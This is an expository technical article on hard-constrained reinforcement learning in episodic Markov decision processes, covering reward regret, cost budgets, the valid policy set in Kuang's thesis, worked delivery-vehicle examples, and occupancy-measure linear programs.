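# Hard-constrained reinforcement learning in episodic Markov decision processes: minimising reward regret within a cost budget

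## Background: episodes, rewards, costs and regret

In hard-constrained reinforcement learning, a learner acts repeatedly in an unknown environment, earning rewards and incurring costs, and must keep its total cost within a fixed budget while giving up as little reward as possible. For example, a vehicle with a limited supply of fuel earns a reward on each trip, but it can learn which roads are quick and which require a lot of fuel only by using fuel to drive them. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, use a car that runs out of gas as their example of a limit that halts learning, and their framework also covers problems such as selling a limited stock at changing prices. Kuang (2020), in *Sample Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of California San Diego,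 posed the problem with one budget for the whole of learning.

### The episodic Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite number $S$ of states and a finite number $A$ of actions. In the episodic version, the learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, for a total of $T = KH$ steps. At step $h$ it observes the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, and receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The next state is $s'$ with probability $p_h(s' \mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions, which is the Markov property, but they may differ from step to step.

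Authors differ on where an episode starts. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, let an adversary choose the first state, while Brantley and colleagues fix it. Fixing it loses little generality, because if the first state is random, one can add a dummy state before it, with no reward or cost, that leads to the real starting states with the right probabilities.

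A constrained MDP gives each step a cost $c_h(s,a)$ as well as a reward, both between 0 and 1. Kuang allows the observed rewards and costs to vary randomly around means the learner does not know, and from here on $r_h$ and $c_h$ stand for those means. The cost has to be kept separate from the reward. If it were subtracted from the reward, a large enough reward could offset any amount by which the costs exceed the budget, which a budget is meant to rule out.

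### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, classify policies in two ways. A policy is Markov if it depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if it can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. It is deterministic if it selects one action, and randomised if it gives a probability for each action. Every deterministic policy is a randomised one that puts all its probability on a single action, and every Markov policy is a history-dependent one that ignores the history, so deterministic Markov policies are the smallest of the four classes and history-dependent randomised policies are the largest.

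In an MDP without constraints, some deterministic state-based policy is optimal from every starting point, so acting optimally does not require history, a classical result according to the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Xia and Yu study a decision maker who wants a high total reward with low variance. The right action then depends on how much reward has already come in, and Markov policies may no longer be optimal. A budget can have a similar effect, since the current state may not record how much fuel, for example, is left. Constraints can also make randomisation worthwhile. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) that a constrained problem may have no deterministic optimal policy. Kuang nevertheless works with deterministic policies, a choice that matters once the budget binds.

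A learner also uses history in a second sense. Before each episode $k$, it uses the data from earlier episodes to choose the policy $\pi_k$ that it will follow throughout the episode. Even a learner that plays only Markov policies can therefore behave differently in episode 100 than in episode 1.

### Value and cost, computed backwards

The value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode for a learner that is in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The cost function $C_h^\pi(s)$ is the same thing for cost:

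$$V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=h}^{H} r_i(s_i,a_i) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big], \qquad C_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=h}^{H} c_i(s_i,a_i) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big].$$

Nobody computes these by listing all possible paths. Nothing remains to earn or spend after the last step, so $V_{H+1}^\pi = C_{H+1}^\pi = 0$, and one works backwards from there:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^\pi(s'),$$
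$$P_h^\pi(s,a) = c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, C_{h+1}^\pi(s').$$

Here $Q$ is the expected reward of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $P$ is the corresponding expected cost. (The capital $P$ is Kuang's notation, and lower-case $p$ denotes the transition probabilities.) For a deterministic policy, $V_h^\pi(s)$ and $C_h^\pi(s)$ are $Q$ and $P$ at the action the policy picks; for a randomised one, they are averages over its actions. The two recursions differ only in whether they add the reward or the cost at each step.

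A delivery vehicle, for example, might operate in episodes of two steps. When it leaves the depot, the road is either clear or jammed, each with probability one half. If the road is jammed, the vehicle can wait or take a detour.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot | Set off | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Clear road | Drive on | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Jam | Wait | 0.4 | 0.1 |
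| 2 | Jam | Detour | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Take the policy that detours in a jam. At step 2 its values are 1.0 on the clear road and 0.8 in the jam, and its costs are 0.2 and 0.7. One step back, at the depot,

$$V_1 = 0 + \tfrac12(1.0) + \tfrac12(0.8) = 0.9, \qquad C_1 = 0.3 + \tfrac12(0.2) + \tfrac12(0.7) = 0.75.$$

The policy that waits has $V_1 = 0.7$ and $C_1 = 0.45$. The detouring vehicle burns 0.5 when the road is clear and 1.0 when it is jammed, so its average cost of 0.75 is not the cost of any single trip.

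Without a budget, the same backward pass also finds the best policy if it uses the action with the highest $Q$ in each state instead of the action the policy picks. This gives the optimal value $V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a)$. In the example, the detour has the highest $Q$ in the jam, so $V_1^* = 0.9$. Minimising cost by the same method picks waiting, and no policy achieves both the highest reward and the lowest cost. Efroni and colleagues warn that this state-by-state method may fail once there is a constraint. The example shows why, since how much the vehicle can burn in a jam within the budget depends on how much it burns on the clear road. The best action in one state therefore depends on the actions taken in the others.

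### Exploration and regret

All of this assumed that someone knows the table. In reinforcement learning the learner does not know it, and sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes. A vehicle that always waits in jams will never learn what the detour is worth. The learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, during the same episodes in which it is supposed to perform well. Exploration also uses up part of the cost budget when there is one.

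Simple strategies do badly. A greedy learner always takes the action that looks best so far, so it may try the better of two actions once, get an unlucky draw and never try it again. The common fix, ε-greedy, is to act at random in a small fixed share ε of steps. The learner then keeps trying every action, but it also keeps making random mistakes forever. Jin and colleagues show that Q-learning, a standard method that updates estimates of $Q$ directly from experience, can need a number of episodes exponential in $H$ when it explores this way. For example, if an environment gives a reward only at the end of one particular sequence of twenty actions, with two actions to choose from at each step, a learner acting at random finds the sequence about once in a million episodes.

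Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing the environment. In the unconstrained problem it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \Big),$$

where $s_1^k$ is the first state of episode $k$. The comparison is with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Because the formula uses expected values, lucky draws do not reduce regret and unlucky ones do not add to it. In the delivery example, each episode in which the learner waits in jams adds $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$. With a budget the best policy overall may be unaffordable, and the choice of benchmark becomes a question in its own right.

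The most important property of regret is how fast it grows with $K$. Rewards in an episode add up to at most $H$, so no learner can have regret above $HK$. Regret that grows in proportion to $K$ is called linear, and it means that the average loss per episode does not approach zero as training continues. Kuang notes that greedy and ε-greedy exploration both lead to linear regret. If regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$ instead, the average loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, so a hundred times as many episodes cut it to a tenth.

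No algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{K}$ in every environment. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) derives lower bounds on regret from a single class of hard environments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, state the floor as

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\big\}$$

up to a constant, and give an algorithm that reaches it for every $K$ apart from logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, and leaving the constant aside, the first term overtakes the second as the binding one at $K = 100$. Up to that point the floor is linear, and even a good learner may lose much of the available reward. At $K = 10{,}000$ the formula gives 5,000, or 0.5 per episode out of a possible 5, and at a million episodes it gives 0.05 per episode. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*,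 removed the remaining logarithmic factors for large $K$. These are worst-case figures. In a fixed environment, regret may grow only like $\log K$.

### Optimism

Most algorithms that achieve $\sqrt{K}$ regret rely on optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting on the most favourable estimates that the data allow. The learner adds a bonus to its estimate of each $Q_h(s,a)$ and takes the action with the highest inflated estimate. The bonus is large for actions it has rarely tried and shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries. The learner loses little if the chosen action is good, and otherwise collects data that bring the estimate down. Lower costs are better, so Brantley and colleagues add the bonus to estimated rewards and subtract it from estimated costs. Kuang does the same, to keep uncertain actions available until the data show that their costs are too high. However,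 underestimating costs can lead the learner to exceed its budget.

The square root comes from adding up the bonuses. As long as the inflated value of the chosen policy is at least the true optimum, the regret of an episode is at most the inflated value minus the policy's true value. That difference consists of the bonuses, and the estimation errors they cover, along the path. The sum $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$ is at most $2\sqrt{n}$, so the total grows like the square root of the number of visits. Strict optimism is not essential. Zamir and colleagues use smaller bonuses that sometimes leave an estimate below the true value, and they bound how much these shortfalls can add to the regret.

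### The two-policy example

An even smaller example than the delivery vehicle shows what a budget does. Each episode has one state and one step, and the learner chooses between two actions.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dear | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The learner has $K = 10$ episodes and a total budget of $B = 5$, or 0.5 per episode if spread evenly. There are only two deterministic policies, one for each action. Without the budget, the high-cost action is best, and each episode that uses the low-cost action adds 0.7 to regret. But using the high-cost action in all ten episodes has an expected cost of 8, which exceeds the budget. Using the low-cost action in all ten has an expected cost of 2, which leaves more than half the budget unspent.

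## The hard-constrained problem and its set of valid policies

### Why the budget applies during learning

Kuang wants the learner to stay within the cost budget during the search for a policy as well as at the end. If the limit applied only to the final policy, the learner could exceed the budget while searching. Kuang argues that the usual assumption that an agent may explore without restriction keeps reinforcement learning out of settings where exploring can do harm. The examples are self-driving cars that must avoid collisions and robots that must avoid catastrophic behaviour. For the robots, Kuang cites a well-known paper on AI safety.

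Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss safe exploration as one of several research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A bad action in a video game loses some score, they write, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground, and some mistakes leave an agent in states it cannot escape. They criticise standard exploration methods, which either pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, for making no attempt to avoid danger. The criticism also applies to Kuang's algorithm, which explores by optimism and relies on the budget to limit its exploration.

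Programmers can sometimes hard-code a safeguard, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues think this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For other cases they list more general approaches, including exploring in simulation, staying among states known to be safe, and taking only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. They also list methods that obey constraints on a separate safety function with high probability, the approach closest to a cost budget.

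Kuang divides existing constrained methods by when they become safe. Lagrangian methods include the cost in the objective with a weight that they adjust during training. They become safe as the policy converges but allow violations before then. Other methods aim to keep the policies safe throughout training. Kuang's examples are the Constrained Policy Optimization of Achiam and colleagues, the step-by-step constraints of Dalal and colleagues, and the methods of Chow and colleagues, which use Lyapunov functions, a tool for proving stability in control theory. Kuang considers guarantees during learning critical for medical treatment and autonomous driving, and looser guarantees sufficient for sponsored search and recommendation.

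A budget on total cost only partly addresses this concern. Each step costs at most 1, so any budget of 1 or more allows a step of the highest possible cost, such as a collision, provided the other steps during learning keep the total within budget. A total budget is therefore better suited to limiting fuel use, spending or machine wear than to preventing events that must not happen even once.

### The definition

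Kuang's Definition 2 states the hard-constrained problem as

$$\min_{\pi_k \in \Pi_B,\; k \in [K]} G_r(K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \le B,$$

where

$$\Pi_B = \Big\{ \pi \in \Pi : \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \le B \Big\}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $[K]$ | The episodes $1, 2, \dots, K$ |
| $\pi_k$ | The policy the learner chooses before episode $k$ and follows throughout it |
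| $s_1^k$ | The state in which episode $k$ starts |
| $C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)$ | The expected cost of episode $k$ under that policy, from that state |
| $B$ | The budget for all $K$ episodes together |
| $\Pi$ | All the policies the learner could choose |
| $\Pi_B$ | The valid policies, which Kuang calls the "shrunken policy space" |
| $G_r(K)$ | The reward regret over all $K$ episodes |

Kuang's policies are deterministic and assign one action to each state at each step, so $\Pi$ has $A^{SH}$ members. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, that is $2^{50}$, or about a million billion. The budget removes some of these policies and may remove all of them. Kuang's model includes a minimum cost per step, $c_{\min}$, so $K$ episodes of $H$ steps cost at least $KHc_{\min}$. In the two-policy example, the minimum total cost is $10 \times 1 \times 0.2 = 2$, so ten episodes cannot fit within a smaller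 budget.

The reward regret $G_r(K)$ is the expected value of the regret $\mathrm{Reg}(K)$ from the unconstrained problem. It still compares the learner with $\pi^*$, the best policy without a budget, so even the best choice within the budget may have positive regret. For given starting states, the learner's choices do not affect the expected reward of $\pi^*$. Minimising regret over the valid choices is therefore equivalent to maximising total expected reward over them.

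### The soft-constrained alternative

Kuang contrasts this with soft-constrained reinforcement learning, in Definition 4. There the learner may choose any policy in $\Pi$, and it minimises a weighted sum of two regrets:

$$\min_{\pi_k \in \Pi,\; k \in [K]} G_r(K) + \lambda G_c(K), \qquad \lambda \in [0,1].$$

The cost regret $G_c(K)$ is the learner's expected cost minus the lowest achievable expected cost, summed over episodes. (Kuang's sentence introducing the definition misprints the symbol for cost regret as $G_r(K)$, but the formula has the right symbols.) Kuang writes $\pi^*$ for the comparison policy in both regrets, although each regret needs a different one. If $\pi^*$ were the high-cost action in both, a learner using the low-cost action would have a cost regret of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ per episode, but Kuang requires both regrets to be at least zero.

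The soft problem is easier to solve. Minimising its objective is the same as maximising the sum of $V_1^{\pi_k} - \lambda C_1^{\pi_k}$ over the episodes, because the learner cannot change the other terms. We can therefore replace each step's reward with $r_h(s,a) - \lambda c_h(s,a)$ and solve an ordinary MDP by working backwards. For the delivery vehicle in a jam, the detour is then worth $0.8 - 0.7\lambda$ and waiting is worth $0.4 - 0.1\lambda$, so the vehicle should detour if $\lambda$ is below $2/3$ and wait if it is above, regardless of what it would have burned on the clear road.

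However, Definition 4 does not contain $B$. In the two-policy example, each dear episode adds nothing to reward regret and 0.6 to cost regret, so it adds $0.6\lambda$ to the combined regret. Each cheap episode adds 0.7 to reward regret and nothing to cost regret. Since $\lambda$ is at most 1, $0.6\lambda$ is always less than 0.7, and the soft learner should use the dear action in all ten episodes. Its expected total cost is then 8, whether the budget is 3, 5 or 9. Kuang's algorithm for the soft problem keeps a running total of the costs it observes but never compares the total with a limit.

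The soft objective can also restrict a learner unnecessarily, because it penalises every unit of cost above the minimum, even when the total is well within the budget. If a vehicle has enough fuel to detour on every trip, the hard constraint permits the detours, while a soft learner with $\lambda = 1$ waits in every jam.

### One policy repeated, or a plan for all episodes

The formula for $\Pi_B$ has a flaw. It defines a set of single policies $\pi \in \Pi$, but its membership condition does not mention $\pi$ and instead sums the costs of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the whole sequence the learner plays. Read literally, $\Pi_B$ therefore contains every policy in $\Pi$ if that sequence fits the budget and is empty otherwise.

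One repair keeps $\Pi_B$ as a set of single policies and asks what each would cost if the learner used it in every episode:

$$\Pi_B^{\text{repeat}} = \Big\{ \pi \in \Pi : \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_1^{\pi}(s_1^k) \le B \Big\}.$$

If every episode starts in the same state, this requires the policy to cost at most $B/K$, the per-episode share of the budget. In the two-policy example the share is 0.5, so the action that costs 0.2 is valid and the one that costs 0.8 is not. The learner must use the valid action in all ten episodes, which earns a total reward of 3 and leaves 3 of the budget of 5 unused.

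The other repair makes the whole sequence the thing that is valid or invalid:

$$\Pi_B^{\text{plan}} = \Big\{ (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K) \in \Pi^K : \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \le B \Big\}.$$

A plan with $m$ high-cost episodes and $10 - m$ low-cost ones has a total cost of $0.8m + 0.2(10 - m) = 2 + 0.6m$ and a total reward of $3 + 0.7m$.

| Dear episodes | Cheap episodes | Expected cost | Expected reward | Within the budget of 5? |
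|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 7.2 | No |
| 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | No |

The best valid plans use each action five times, in any order. They cost exactly 5 and earn 6.5, more than twice what repeating the lower-cost action earns. They involve no randomisation, because the learner uses one deterministic policy in some episodes and another in the rest. Of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible plans, 638 are valid, and 252 of these earn 6.5.

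The difference does not fade as learning goes on. If the budget grows with the number of episodes, so that $B = K/2$, repeating the cheap action earns $0.3K$ while alternating the two actions earns $0.65K$ (for even $K$). The gap of $0.35K$ is linear in $K$. A learner restricted to repeatable policies thus has linear regret against the best plan even if it makes no mistakes. How large the gap is depends on the budget:

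| Budget for ten episodes | Best reward from one repeated policy | Best reward from a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | No valid policy | No valid plan |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 7.9 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With a single repeated policy, the reward stays at 3 until the budget reaches 8, then jumps to 10. With a plan, each additional 0.6 of budget allows one more high-cost episode. The two repairs agree only when the budget is so tight that it allows only the low-cost action, or so loose that it rules nothing out.

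When validity is defined for the whole plan, no single episode's policy is valid or invalid by itself. The high-cost action in episode 3 is within budget if the other nine episodes include at most four more high-cost ones. In a plan with six high-cost episodes, replacing any one of them with a low-cost episode brings the total back within budget, so the violation can't be attributed to a particular episode. The learner must therefore keep at least $0.2(10 - k)$ of the budget for the episodes that remain after episode $k$. After six high-cost episodes it has spent 4.8 in expectation, which leaves 0.2, but the remaining four episodes will cost at least 0.8. The plan has already failed, although the running total will not pass 5 until the eighth episode if the remaining episodes are low-cost.

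Kuang's text supports both repairs. The phrase "shrunken policy space" and the earlier explanation that a budget eliminates infeasible policies fit a set of single policies. So does the algorithm UCB-HCQ, which compares each action's estimated cost with a fixed fraction of the budget, at most $1/K$ in the regret theorem. But Kuang states the goal as finding policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ whose summed cost stays within $B$, which is a condition on a plan. The plan version is the better reading of the problem because it enforces the budget exactly as stated and does not exclude rewards achievable within it. The repeated-policy version is stricter but simpler to check.

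### Dependence on the starting states

Both versions depend on where the episodes start, because $s_1^k$ appears in the condition. Suppose the delivery vehicle has two depots. The road from the northern depot is always clear, and the road from the southern one is always jammed. A vehicle that detours in jams then burns $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$ on a trip from the north and $0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0$ on a trip from the south. With ten trips and a budget of 7.5, this policy is valid if at most five trips start in the south. If six do, it burns 8.0 in total and is invalid.

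Varying starts also allow a sequence of valid policies to exceed the budget in the repeated-policy version. Suppose one policy costs 1 from the north depot and nothing from the south, and another costs nothing from the north and 1 from the south. If five of ten trips start at each depot and the budget is 5, both policies are valid because each costs exactly 5 when repeated. But a learner that switches between them and always uses the policy that costs 1 from that trip's depot incurs a total cost of 10. The separate constraint on the sum in Definition 2 is therefore necessary, though it would be redundant if every episode started in the same state.

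Most papers avoid the difficulty by fixing the initial state or its distribution. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) gives this dependence as the reason, and instead studies policies under a uniform feasibility constraint. This constraint requires a policy to stay within budget from every starting state, so the two-depot vehicle with a share of 0.75 per trip may never detour, even if all its trips start in the north. If an adversary chooses each starting state, as in the model of Jin and colleagues, nobody can determine in advance whether a plan will be valid, even with full knowledge of the costs and transitions, because the learner sees each starting state only when its episode begins.

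The best choice among valid policies changes as well. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023)

 illustrates this with a two-state example in which the best policy within the constraint depends on the initial distribution and is randomised for all but two values of it. Once there is a constraint, as Brantley and colleagues point out, one can guarantee optimality only for the initial state distribution, and not from every state at once. This has a price in their analysis: a standard proof technique relies on a policy that is optimal everywhere, and without it their regret bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ than the unconstrained one. Kuang's Definition 2 ends with the words "for all $s$" in front of the optimal policies, which a constrained problem cannot in general deliver.

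Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study what happens when a policy computed for one initial distribution is used under another. A policy's expected cost is linear in the initial distribution. If a fraction $q$ of trips starts in the south, detouring costs $0.5 + 0.5q$ per trip on average, which fits a share of 0.75 as long as $q$ is at most one half. They measure how far the policy breaks the constraint and how much less reward it earns than the best policy allowed the same violation. If $q$ rises to 0.8, the detouring vehicle costs 0.9, which is 0.15 too much, but it loses no reward by the second measure because no policy with a limit of 0.9 earns more. A policy that takes the initial state into account could be optimal for every distribution, but finding it requires solving a separate problem for each initial state, which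 they consider intractable when there are many. They therefore use the solution for one distribution to bound how much a new solution could gain under another.

### The learner does not know the valid set

The learner knows $B$ and $K$, but not the costs and transition probabilities, which have been treated as known so far. It has to estimate them to calculate $C_1^\pi$, so it cannot work out $\Pi_B$ before it starts. At that point it knows only that an episode costs between 0 and $H$, so it can be certain that a plan is valid only if $B$ is at least $KH$. With a budget that large, every plan is valid.

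Data narrow this down slowly. Suppose the observed costs in the two-policy example vary between 0 and 1 around their means. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the average of $n$ observations lies within about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ of the true mean with probability at least 95 per cent. If a learner tries the costly action five times and sees an average cost of 0.8, the true mean could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1, so the learner cannot yet tell whether the action costs more than the per-episode budget share of 0.5. To establish that the action exceeds this share, the learner needs 21 tries with the same average, which cost 16.8 in total, more than three times the whole budget. With 1,000 episodes and a budget of 500, the same 21 tries use about 3 per cent of the budget.

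In the meantime the learner has to act on an estimated set. If all episodes start in the same state and policies are judged as if repeated, the true set lies between two estimates with high probability:

$$\{\pi : \overline{C}^{\pi} \le B/K\} \;\subseteq\; \Pi_B^{\text{repeat}} \;\subseteq\; \{\pi : \underline{C}^{\pi} \le B/K\}.$$

$\overline{C}^{\pi}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost, which is probably too high, and $\underline{C}^{\pi}$ is an optimistic one, which is probably too low. After five tries, the high-cost action is in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic one. Using the optimistic set keeps every valid policy available, but the learner may also play invalid ones. Using the pessimistic set avoids invalid policies, but this set may be empty at the start.

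Brantley and colleagues conclude that any method which explores without data from other policies must sometimes violate constraints. They consider this acceptable for a car that occasionally runs out of fuel, but not for drug recommendations in severe illness, where they suggest that the algorithm may need data collected in advance, even if collecting it is expensive. Another remedy is to give the learner a policy already known to cost strictly less than the budget, so that it can act safely while it gathers data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues use such a policy in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. They ask whether the violation can be smaller than in earlier algorithms, which achieved reward regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ but let the violation grow at the same rate, ignoring logarithmic factors.

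### Expected cost and observed cost

Definition 2 limits the sum of expected costs. Kuang also describes learning as ending as soon as the learner violates the constraint, and UCB-HCQ implements this by adding up its observed costs and stopping when the total exceeds $B$. Kuang remarks that the stopping time is hard to determine because costs are random. A stopping rule based only on expected costs would not have this difficulty.

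A plan can pass either test and fail the other. The vehicle with one depot detours in jams and burns 0.5 or 1.0 per trip with equal probability, so over two trips it burns 1.5 in expectation. With a budget of 1.5 its plan is valid, but with probability one quarter it meets two jams, burns 2.0, and has to stop during the second trip. With a budget of 1.4 the plan is invalid, but with probability one quarter both roads are clear, the vehicle burns only 1.0, and the process never stops. Definition 2 does not cover a learner that stops early, because its sums run over all $K$ episodes. Even with stopping, the observed total can exceed $B$ by up to the cost of one step, because UCB-HCQ checks the total only after it has incurred the latest cost.

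## How an expected-cost budget restricts the policy space

Definition 2 uses expected cost, which makes the search for the best policy a linear problem. Suppose the learner already knows the rewards, costs and transition probabilities, every episode starts in the same state $s_1$, and the expected cost of an episode may be at most the per-episode share of the budget, $b = B/K$. Suppose also that policies may randomise, unlike Kuang's. A policy is then valid if $C_1^\pi(s_1) \le b$, and the task is to find the valid policy with the highest expected reward.

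### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy gives the probability that the policy is in each state and takes each action at each step:

$$q_h^\pi(s,a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_h = s,\; a_h = a).$$

Suppose the delivery vehicle detours in half of its jams. It sets off from the depot with probability 1, drives on along a clear road with probability 1/2, waits in a jam with probability 1/4 and detours with probability 1/4. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these numbers:

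$$V_1^\pi(s_1) = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h^\pi(s,a)\, r_h(s,a), \qquad C_1^\pi(s_1) = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h^\pi(s,a)\, c_h(s,a).$$

For this vehicle they come to 0.8 and 0.6. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) point out in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward, whatever the reward function. The same holds for costs, so we can choose among occupancy measures instead of policies.

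Not every list of probabilities is an occupancy measure. The probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there, which gives the flow constraints:

$$\sum_a q_1(s,a) = \mathbb{1}\{s = s_1\}, \qquad \sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad (h \ge 2),$$

together with $q_h(s,a) \ge 0$. The vehicle meets a jam with probability 1/2, so its probabilities of waiting and detouring must add up to 1/2. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy these constraints come from a policy, which one recovers by dividing:

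$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} q_h(s,a')}.$$

*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) says that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Strictly, this holds only for states that the policy reaches. At other states, the formula for recovering a policy from its occupancy measure divides zero by zero, and the policy can take any action without changing the measure.

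The recovered policy is Markov. A history-dependent policy also satisfies the flow constraints, so some Markov policy has the same expected reward and expected cost. A vehicle with a limit on expected fuel use therefore gains nothing by tracking how much fuel it has used in the episode, though tracking can help when the limit applies to the fuel it actually burns.

### The linear program

The best valid policy solves

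$$\max_{q} \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le b$$

and the flow constraints. Everything in it is linear in $q$. Efroni and colleagues credit Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs with showing that linear programming solves such problems. The program has $SAH$ unknowns, $SH$ flow equations and one budget constraint. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, that means 100 unknowns and 50 equations, whereas a search through the deterministic policies would have to deal with $2^{50}$ of them.

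For the delivery vehicle, the flow constraints leave one free variable, the probability $d$ that a trip includes a detour, which lies between 0 and 1/2. The expected reward is $0.7 + 0.4d$ and the expected cost is $0.45 + 0.6d$. With a share of 0.6, the best choice is $d = 1/4$, which means taking a detour in half of all jams on average.

By linearity, if a learner plays $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the average of their occupancy measures also satisfies the flow constraints, so a single randomised policy has the same average reward and cost. With a fixed starting state and a known environment, no plan within the total budget $B$ can therefore earn more in expectation than repeating the best randomised policy with share $b$. The gap of $0.35K$ between repeated policies and plans arose because the repeated policies had to be deterministic.

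### The shape of the valid set

The flow constraints define a polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces, like a cube but usually in many dimensions. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, and every other point is a weighted average of corners. A linear objective reaches its maximum at some corner, so an MDP without constraints has a deterministic optimal policy.

The budget adds one half-space constraint, which removes the part of the polytope where the expected cost exceeds $b$. This removes some corners and creates new ones where the constraint's boundary crosses an edge between a policy below the budget and one above it. The policy at a new corner is usually randomised. If any policy meets the budget, an optimal one exists, because a continuous objective attains its maximum on a closed and bounded set, as *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches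 in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes.

In the two-policy example, the polytope is a line segment with the cheap action at one end and the dear action at the other. A policy that uses the dear action with probability $x$ earns $0.3 + 0.7x$ and costs $0.2 + 0.6x$. When $b$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the budget allows $x$ up to $(b - 0.2)/0.6$, and the best valid policy earns

$$V^*(b) = 0.3 + \tfrac{7}{6}(b - 0.2).$$

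| Share $b$ | Highest valid probability of the dear action | Best expected reward | Best expected reward without randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | No valid policy | None | None |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 1/4 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.79 | 59/60 | 0.988 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The set of valid policies is empty when the budget $b$ is below 0.2, grows steadily as $b$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and contains every policy from 0.8 on. At $b = 0.5$, the randomised policy earns 6.5 over ten episodes, the same as a plan that uses each action five times. At $b = 0.79$, it earns 9.88, while the best deterministic plan earns 9.3 because it cannot use the higher-cost action for a fraction of an episode. This rounding loss stays below 0.7 in total for any number of episodes, so the loss per episode is negligible over a long run.

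### How much randomisation a budget requires

With a single budget, the best valid policy need only randomise in one state at one step, and only between two actions. This follows from a counting argument, because a corner solution of a linear program has no more positive unknowns than binding constraints. Once states that the policy never reaches at a given step are excluded, each remaining pair of a state and a step contributes one flow equation and at least one positive unknown, since the policy must take some action there. The budget adds one more equation, which allows at most one extra action in the whole policy.

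Similar results hold for other ways of adding up rewards. For long-run average rewards, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more states than there are constraints. The proof assumes that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. For discounted rewards, where later steps count for less, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) shows that the number of actions an optimal policy needs beyond those of a deterministic policy is at most the number of constraints.

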